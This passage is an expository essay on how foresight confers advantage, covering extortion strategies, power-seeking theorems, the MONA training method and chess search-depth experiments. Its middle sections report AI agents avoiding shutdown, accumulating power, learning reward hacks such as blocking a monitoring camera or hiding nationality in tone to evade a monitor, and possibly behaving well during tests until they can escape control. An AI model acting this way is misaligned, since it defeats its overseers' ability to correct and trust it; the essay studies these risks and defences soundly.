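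In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, listed in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that when the game is repeated without end, one player can force the other to accept an unequal split.

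As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, the player needs only a rule that depends on the previous round and enforces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. One such rule works like this:

| Previous round (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner's points | Opponent's points | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 22/26 |
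| cooperated, defected | 0 | 5 | 13/26 |
| defected, cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's increases and decreases in cooperation must cancel out, since its rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. After mutual cooperation, its chance of cooperating falls from 1, because it has just cooperated, to 22/26, a change of −4/26. The changes after the other three outcomes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. In every row, the change multiplied by 26 equals

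(extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1)

The changes average zero, so this expression averages zero too. This means that whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average score exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as the opponent's does.

If the opponent always cooperates, they earn about 1.91 per round and the extortioner earns about 3.73, more than the 3 that each would get from steady cooperation. If the opponent always defects, both earn 1. An opponent who cares only about their own score should therefore always cooperate, even though this also raises the extortioner's score. But an opponent who can influence the extortioner's choice of rule has a reason to refuse, as firm B did, because refusing lowers the opponent's score by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

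The extortioner uses foresight only before play, when it chooses a rule to which the other player's best reply benefits the extortioner. The exact three-to-one split requires an endless game, fixed payoffs and an opponent who cannot leave. It also requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out.

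People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired people with computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and participants knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Participants might have been more willing to lose money to punish unfairness if the extortioner had been human.

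Later research disagrees more about whether extortioners can keep their advantage than about the mathematics. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. An extortioner who adapts has a reason to compromise with a player who accepts only equal shares, because each then earns 3 points instead of 1. But according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners hold out when they earn something extra for being the more competitive player. For example, a company that receives a bonus for finishing ahead of its competitor might prefer a costly stalemate to an equal split.

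### When foresight gains nothing

In the duopoly and the prisoner's dilemma, players can gain or lose together, so each has something to threaten or offer. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem*, proved in 1928, shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*. One player has a strategy that guarantees at least this amount on average, and the other has a strategy that keeps them from averaging more. A player who uses such a strategy is playing the equilibrium.

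The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. Against an opponent who picks each option at random a third of the time, any plan wins, loses and draws equally often, however far ahead the player looks and even if the player knows the opponent's strategy perfectly. If the opponent instead picks rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two options 30 per cent each, a player who always picks paper wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent, a gain that comes entirely from the opponent's mistake.

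A learner makes such mistakes while it is still learning, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games an optimizer's total gain above the game's value can never exceed the learner's regret. For standard learning methods, the limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Making a game 100 times as long therefore raises the limit on total gain only about tenfold, and lowers the limit on average gain per round to about a tenth.

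This protection depends on the opponent being able to find the equilibrium. Anyone can randomise between three options, but nobody can compute perfect play in chess, so a master can start without a knight and still beat a beginner. The theorem also doesn't rule out bad luck in a single game or protect a player against two others who combine. It doesn't cover most conflicts between companies or governments, because they are not zero-sum. When A led the market, for example, the firms' joint profit fell from 32 to 27.

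### How small advantages add up

Suppose better foresight wins a player 51 per cent of exchanges, each for one unit of money or territory. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of only about 7 rating points. Play continues until one side has everything. If the player wins each exchange with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, starts with i of the N units, and each exchange is independent of the others, the chance of taking everything is

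(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

When p is exactly 0.5, the chance is simply i/N.

| Starting units: player and rival | Chance of taking everything at 50% | Chance at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 88% |
| 500 and 500 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| 1 and 9 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 and 90 | 10% | 34% |
| 100 and 900 | 10% | 98% |

A player that wins 51 per cent of exchanges, rather than half, more than triples its chances of winning overall when it starts with 10 units against 90. It almost always wins when it starts with 100 against 900, because each exchange at first risks only a hundredth of its resources. It can therefore survive a run of bad luck, whereas a player that risks everything at once may be ruined before a small advantage has any effect. The calculation assumes that the player's rate of winning stays the same however rich it becomes. If wealth bought better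 information or equipment, the advantage would grow.

But a small advantage takes a long time to decide the contest. If each player starts with 50 units, the contest lasts about 1,900 exchanges on average, or nearly 37 years at one a week. After 100 exchanges, the better player has a 54 per cent chance of being ahead and a 38 per cent chance of being behind. A government that fights one war in a generation, or a company that makes one large acquisition a decade, gets few chances to benefit from being right slightly more often.

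Correlated luck has the same effect as larger stakes. If a single event, such as a recession, decides ten exchanges at once in the same direction, a contest in which each player has 50 units becomes equivalent to one in which each has 5. The better player's chance of taking everything drops from 88 to 55 per cent. If the better player starts with 10 units against 90, the chance drops from 34 to 12 per cent, which is only slightly higher than it would be with no advantage.

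Opponents can also respond before they lose everything. If several rivals share what they know and reduce the better player's success rate from 51 to 49 per cent, that player, starting with 10 of the 100 units, takes everything less than 1 per cent of the time. A rival can also leave. If two players start with 50 units each and the weaker one leaves after losing 10, the better player has a 95 per cent chance of reaching that point, but the rival still has 40 units to use elsewhere.

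## Why distant goals make power useful, and what a short horizon prevents

The rules of a game give players a reason to win, but outside games, an agent that can outmanoeuvre everyone else might have no use for what it could gain. The main reason to expect otherwise is *instrumental convergence*, a thesis whose best-known proponents are Omohundro and Bostrom. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps towards a further goal. The thesis is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual candidates are staying in operation, gathering resources and information, and keeping options open. All of these are plausibly forms of *power*, the ability to reach many different outcomes.

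Power generally takes time to gain and more time to use, so its appeal depends on how much an agent cares about later outcomes.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent can take outcome A now, or pass through a state with no reward and choose between outcomes B, C and D one step later. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might draw the value of each outcome at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

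Let x be the value of A and m the highest of the other three values. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth γm, so the agent should wait if γm is greater than x. Since x is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the chance that it falls below γm is γm itself. The highest of three such draws averages 3/4, so the overall chance that waiting is best is

0.75γ

The chance is 75 per cent without discounting and 37.5 per cent when γ is 0.5. If the options open only after k steps, it is 0.75γ^k.

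| Discount factor | Options open after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 68% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |

An agent whose planning horizon ends before the options open will always take A.

Extra options do little for an impatient agent. With n options instead of three, the chance that waiting one step is the better choice is γn/(n + 1). A thousand options raise that chance to 99.9 per cent when γ is 1, but only to just under 50 per cent when γ is 0.5. Danger has the same effect as delay. With three options and a one-in-three chance of losing everything while waiting, even a perfectly patient agent should wait only half the time.

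### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. They work with Markov decision processes, and define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over the goals the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the agent in the example stays in whichever outcome it chooses and collects its value at every step, then for any γ the state leading to B, C and D has a power of 3/4, and A has a power of 1/2. Yet an agent with a γ of 0.5 will usually do better to take A, so choosing the more powerful state isn't always worth the delay in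 reward.

Any four different values can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. The highest value goes to B, C or D in 18 of them, so a perfectly patient agent waits in three quarters of the cases, whatever the values are. Turner and colleagues therefore don't need to assume that values are uniformly distributed.

Their main theorem extends this argument to sets of long-run destinations, where a destination is a state the agent can stay in or a cycle it can repeat for ever. Suppose that swapping some states with others turns one set of destinations into part of another set. Then, of all the ways to reassign a given list of rewards to the states, at least as many favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The theorem assumes that:

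- the environment has a finite number of states and actions;
- the agent always knows which state it is in and behaves optimally;
- it maximises its average reward over an endless future, so it doesn't discount at all;
- the two sets share no states with the agent's other worthwhile destinations.

Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Because shutdown is only one of the many places the agent could end up, some other outcome is better under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while an agent that survives can reach thousands of other destinations. Survival is therefore best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

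Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for every discount factor, but it applies only when one action makes available a copy of every option the other does, with the same timing. The delayed options in the example don't meet that condition, so discounting can reverse the majority.

Even without discounting, moving towards the state with more power can be the worse choice for most goals. In one small environment in the paper, a step towards a state with a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, and a step towards a state with a power of 2/3 is best for the rest. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

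Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many other ways of making decisions produce the same tendency. It depends on whether the decision-maker is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it towards the choice that keeps more options open.

Developers also train agents rather than giving them goals at random, and training rules out many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the goals that remain, those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored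 it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal favours shutting down, but it could instead reach any of n other states and keep returning to them. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of these states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent never visited any of these states in training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

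The discount factor determines how many states count towards n. A state counts only if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed one. If the agent arrives after k steps and can then stay, the condition is

γ^(k − 1) / (1 − γ) > 1

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, a state gives the agent a reason to stay in operation only if it is one step away. With γ at 0.9, the state can be up to 22 steps away, and with γ at 0.99, up to 459. A more patient agent, which has a higher γ, therefore has many more reasons to stay in operation.

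Two of the proof's assumptions make shutdown less attractive to the agent. The agent collects the value of shutdown only once, and no state can have a negative value, so carrying on can never be worse than nothing. The proof also assumes that the agent can't reach anything it met in training from the new situation, and that training picks at random among all the goals that fit. The random pick is the hardest assumption to defend, because training may strongly favour some of these goals over others.

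### Carlsmith and Soares on capable planners

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without counting goals. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system can plan and understands the effects of gaining power (strategic awareness).
2. Its objectives lead it to behave in ways that its designers did not intend.
3. Power is useful for achieving almost any objective.
4. Other things being equal, the system therefore has an incentive to gain and keep power, and by default its behaviour will reflect that incentive.

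Both abilities in the first step are necessary. For example, a route planner that does not represent its own off switch cannot plan to protect it, however well it plans routes.

One objection is that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems won't share that history. Carlsmith replies that his argument depends on power being useful, not on AI systems resembling humans. He is more sympathetic to the related point that human evolution involved no effort to produce creatures that don't seek power, so developers who make that effort might find it fairly easy.

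Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to doubt that developers can build a system that is good at long tasks but doesn't "want" anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he argues that a system can finish a long and difficult task only if it keeps finding ways around unexpected obstacles. The best way to predict such a system is to ask what result it is steering towards, which is all Soares means by "wanting".

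His argument applies much more to tasks with surprises, such as building a business, than to long but routine ones, such as checking a million files. It also doesn't establish how long an AI will keep wanting something, since a chess engine's goals end with the game. Researchers disagree about whether training on short tasks can produce goals that continue after those tasks end.

### Ranking options by power

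An observer can use power to predict what an agent will do only if the observer can tell which of the agent's options gives it more power. Tarsney (2025) finds in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this is often impossible.

Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and choose between branches of a finite decision tree. Each branch offers certain *lotteries*, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. But most real choices open some possibilities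 and close off others, so neither branch's set contains the other's.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, or by anything else, can fill this gap. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, an agent might choose between these two abilities:

- **Exclusion:** rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely.
- **Promotion:** give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

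An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Exclusion gives it an expected value of 1, and promotion gives it 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Exclusion gives it 1/3, and promotion gives it 1/2. An observer who doesn't know how easily an agent is satisfied therefore can't tell which ability the agent would prefer.

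The same difference matters in the example with A, B, C and D. With γ at 0.99, 75 per cent of agents wait if each values only one outcome, which is equally likely to be any of the four. If each agent instead dislikes only one outcome and is equally happy with the rest, only the 25 per cent that dislike A wait. The figure of 0.75γ therefore depends on drawing values uniformly. With no discounting, at least half of all goals favour waiting or are indifferent, but a slight preference for sooner rewards can bring that share below half if agents are equally happy with most outcomes.

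Tarsney's exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position, and being close to absolute power is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to an agent that has a real chance of dominating everyone than to one that has many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The motive to seek power is thus tied to ability, and is strongest in an agent whose foresight can actually bring control.

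An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises only when agents want different things and will not defer.

### From a useful goal to a pursued one

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that we can infer from this what agents will do. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To support fears of catastrophe, an argument must show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* and argues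 that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem and suggests that many of his points apply to later theorems built on it. His first objection is that the theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown. An agent that wants to keep running need not want to rule anyone, and power as Turner and colleagues define it is equally useful to an agent that wants to save whales.

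He also questions how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, which would make the danger easy to fix. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents prefer. In the earlier example, splitting A into three versions lowers a patient agent's chance of waiting from 75 to 50 per cent, but only if the agent cares which version it gets.

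Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who would rather help an elderly woman across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have avoided the reverse preference, even though the two preferences differ by a single swap. Listing more crimes the person could commit doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the agent's training, but they still need to assume that the agent's goal is picked at random from those. Tarsney also says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

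Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models are unlikely to have seriously bad goals. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can describe good conduct without following it, so the answer is weak evidence about what GPT-4o would do if it had the means to act.

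The theorems support the claim that if an agent is patient and its goals are close to arbitrary, it will usually have a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. They don't show that training produces such goals, or that an agent with this reason would act on it regardless of the harm to others. Developers who are unsure what goals their training produces can still try to make the agent less patient.

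### Planning with a deliberately short horizon

The most direct approach is to limit how far ahead the planner calculates. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a planner that chooses its actions using a model of the world that stops after a fixed number of steps. Its designers know this model is false, since the real world continues past that point.

An agent that plans only ten steps ahead has no reason to build a factory that takes twelve steps to finish, or to win over an ally who will be useful only in the twentieth. The limit moves forward with the agent, so an unstarted factory still looks worthless at the next step. A reward beyond the limit cannot influence the plan however large it is, whereas a large enough one could under discounting. However, the agent still has a reason to take any form of power that becomes useful within ten steps. It also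 ignores harm that comes later, and it is no use for work that requires planning further ahead.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that aims to keep the benefits of long-term planning while removing some of its dangers. It applies to *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by rewarding its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow later, so the agent can learn elaborate plans that nobody understands. Some of these plans are *multi-step reward hacks*, which earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want and require at least two steps that achieve little separately.

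MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each action only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must judge without seeing how things turn out. In the example with A, B, C and D, the overseer might give the step into the empty state an approval of 0.75, the average value of the best outcome it leads to. A completely myopic agent would then take that step whenever A is worth less than 0.75, which is 75 per cent of the time, as often as a perfectly patient agent. MONA can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour, including seeking power, but only when the overseer sees the point of it.

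Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and code that passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each kind of training ten times.

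**Judging loans.** The same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the new text. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score, which was about as high as possible without using nationality, stayed the same.

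In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and then push in a second box. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in two took 25, the agent would earn 0.90 and 1.75 points respectively. A fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended. Blocking the camera became more common as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's optimisation horizon.

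*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for a neural-network version of the camera task, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath also tested a more realistic source of approval. The original experiment calculated approval from a policy already known to behave well, which a real overseer would not have. Heath instead trained two classifiers, one to estimate the chance of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the chance of hacking, and used the difference between their estimates as the reward.

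| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only mildly encouraging, because an agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to learn the hack. Heath, an independent researcher, used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he thinks the failures come from too little training. These runs don't show whether the hacking would return with full training.

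### What MONA gives up

The drawback of MONA is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or even impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacks people can probably still detect and correct. With a far-sighted agent, the same limit provides the protection, because training no longer rewards the agent for seeing further than its overseer. A developer whose competitors use ordinary training would have a strong reason not to accept this limit.

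An agent trained with MONA can still cheat in a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A developer must therefore keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm, but Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so an agent that acquired long-term aims in some other way could keep them.

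The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the resulting score as the approval for the first step. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. This is a problem in practice because checking results is often the easiest and most accurate way to judge an action.

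### Banning long-term planners, and combining short-term ones

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. These agents are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

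Cohen and colleagues favour a ban over a safety test because they think no test would be both safe and informative. A very capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If the testers instead gave it a real opportunity to escape human control, the test itself could cause a disaster. The argument is strongest for agents that can plan around their testers, so regulators would need to identify such agents before they are built. Cohen and colleagues therefore look at the resources that go into a system as well as its behaviour. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a "long" period, and they could not work this out from the length of the tasks a system can complete.

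People can combine short-horizon systems to serve long-horizon ends, as Carlsmith points out, so a limit on each system may not limit what they do together. Suppose a company trains one system to write five-year plans and rewards it only for how good each plan looks when it is written. A second system turns the plan into weekly targets, and a third carries out each day's work. None of them has a goal beyond its own output, but together they pursue a five-year aim. The company's managers could read the plan before passing it on, which would keep much of the protection that MONA offers. If they connected the systems directly to save time, nobody would check the plan before the daily work began.

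## Game experiments: how playing strength grows with search depth

Board games let researchers test directly how much look-ahead improves play. They can play two copies of a program against each other in a long match, with one copy searching a ply deeper. Both copies use the same value function, set of openings and amount of memory. If the deeper-searching copy scores more than half the points, and the match is long enough to rule out luck, the extra ply must be the reason. Matches between people can't isolate the effect of depth like this.

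"Search depth" in these experiments is usually a program setting rather than the exact depth searched in every line. A chess program set to ten plies stops searching some unpromising lines earlier and searches others, such as a series of checks, beyond ten plies.

### From Belle to Fritz

In 1982 the computer scientist Ken Thompson tested the effect of search depth with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He ran 100 games between versions that differed by one ply, at depths from 3 to 8. On average, each extra ply added 246 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 80 per cent. A year later, he and Joe Condon ran another 300 games at depths from 4 to 9 and found a gain of 217 points per ply, or 78 per cent. The gain did not clearly shrink at greater depths in either experiment, and other teams later found gains of about 200 points per ply with other programs. It seemed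 that chess programs could keep improving at the same rate as long as they could search deeper.

But Thompson's matches were only 20 games long. If a program scores 78 per cent over 20 games, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 96 per cent, so the extra ply could add anywhere from 70 to 550 rating points. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that a match needs at least 1,000 games to show whether the gains are shrinking, and that no earlier experiment had enough games to measure them reliably.

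Heinz used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He first had it play 2,500 games against an identical copy, with both searching to a depth of 8. White scored 51.4 per cent, so the program's collection of openings did not noticeably favour either colour. He then ran seven matches in which one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. The percentages below are for the deeper copy, and the last column excludes draws.

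| Search depths | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo gain | Share of decisive games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 71% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 73% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 69% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 66% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 66% | 112 | 80% |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 64% | 101 | 79% |
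| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 62% | 84 | 75% |

The gain fell by half, from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth. The margins of error for the four deepest matches lie entirely below those for the first two, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Heinz could not establish exactly how fast the gains shrink, and he tested only one program.

Each extra ply takes more computation than the last. Even with perfect pruning, searching two plies deeper takes about 35 times as much computation, whether a program goes from 5 to 7 or from 10 to 12. In Heinz's matches, going from 5 to 7 added 328 points and going from 10 to 12 added 185. Fritz prunes more aggressively than this, so its computation would have grown more slowly, but it would still have multiplied with each ply.

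### What the draws hide

Part of the decline comes from draws, which rose from 31 to 52 per cent of games. As more games end in draws, both sides' scores move closer to 50 per cent, even if one side is clearly better.

Among games that had a winner, the deeper copy's share fell only from 85 to 75 per cent, as the last column of the table shows. If draws had stayed at 36 per cent, the twelfth ply would have been worth about 116 points instead of 84. By that calculation, the rise in draws accounts for a little over a third of the fall from 169 points, and the deeper copy's smaller share of wins in the other games accounts for the rest.

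Better play probably explains the draws. Once both sides rarely make a losing mistake, a slightly better move often doesn't change the result. Heinz describes a related experiment in which Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. From the ninth ply onwards, each extra ply changed Crafty's preferred move in 15 to 17 per cent of positions, and this rate hardly declined with depth. Deeper search therefore kept changing Crafty's decisions at depths where, in Heinz's matches with Fritz, such changes affected fewer results.

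Heinz's games were also long enough for a small advantage to take effect. They lasted about 65 moves on average, so the copy that searched deeper had about 65 chances to find something its opponent missed.

Playing against a copy probably exaggerates the value of depth. The deeper copy searches nearly everything its opponent searches and a little more, whereas an unrelated opponent may correctly evaluate positions that the copy evaluates wrongly at any depth. Ferreira (2013), in *The Impact of the Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength*, related the search depth of the program Houdini to human ratings. He estimated a gain of about 66 points per ply up to a depth of 20, which corresponds to an expected score of 59 per cent. That is lower than any of Heinz's figures, but Ferreira used a different program and mostly greater depths, so the choice of opponent may not explain the whole difference.

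### How AlphaZero combines judgement and search

Belle and Fritz relied on value functions that people had written. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, starts with only the rules and learns its own value function by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues described it in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*.

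AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things. One is a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The other is a *prior* for each legal move, meaning the network's first guess at how likely that move is to be the right one. The program uses both in a *tree search*, which builds up a branching record of possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through the part of the tree it has already explored.
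2. When it reaches a position it has not seen before, it asks the network for a value and a set of priors.
3. It adds that value to the running average of every move that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
4. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and then plays the move it has tried most often.

In the first step, the program chooses the move with the highest total of

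average value so far + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of times it has searched from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c sets how much it explores. The second part is large for moves that look plausible but have had little attention.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has searched 100 times from a position. It has tried a quiet move 90 times, with an average value of 0.20 and a prior of 0.6. It has tried a sacrifice 9 times, with an average of 0.05 and a prior of 0.3. The quiet move's total is 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27 and the sacrifice's is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so the program tries the sacrifice next. If five more tries don't improve the sacrifice's average, the program goes back to the quiet move. If it finds a strong attack, the average rises and it keeps searching the sacrifice. The program therefore searches deeply where the choice is close and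 spends little time elsewhere.

The search also trains the network. After each game, the program adjusts the priors towards the moves its searches favoured, and the values towards the game's final result. The network learns to suggest immediately what previously took hundreds of trials to find. This improves the next search, which then provides better training data. Because the values predict the final result, with no discount for delay, AlphaZero's planning horizon covers the whole game even when its search stops after a few moves.

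In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 60 million, so its better judgement more than made up for searching a thousandth as many positions. The many draws compressed the rating gap between the programs. AlphaZero won 96 per cent of the decisive games but scored only 57 per cent overall, a lead of about 50 Elo points.

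### Exchanging training for search

If a network can learn from the results of searching, a developer can use more computation in training so that the agent needs less search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells. For every tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search computation during play.

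A developer can train an agent once, but the agent has to search at every move. A developer who expects to use an agent millions of times therefore has a strong reason to train it longer and let it search less. Training can replace search until none is left, and some networks already play strong chess without any. A limit on how long an AI system may compute before acting would therefore only weakly limit its foresight, because the developer could build in much of that foresight during training.

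Hex cannot end in a draw, so it also offers a check on the chess results. An agent with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time, and this advantage disappeared only when the agents came close to perfect play, whereas Fritz's shrank steadily with strength. Shrinking returns in a game may therefore partly reflect the limits of the game, because nobody can improve on a perfect move. Business and politics have no obvious limit of that kind, but they also lack a fixed scale for measuring the gains.

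### Planning without seeing the opponent's pieces

In chess and Hex, both players see the whole board. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, on a ten-by-ten board. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the two pieces, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, while a player in Texas hold'em poker can be dealt only 1,326 different hands.

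In games with hidden information, a player might bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. The bluff works only if the player also advances strong pieces that way often enough to worry the opponent. The move's value therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces, which searching from the actual position cannot reveal.

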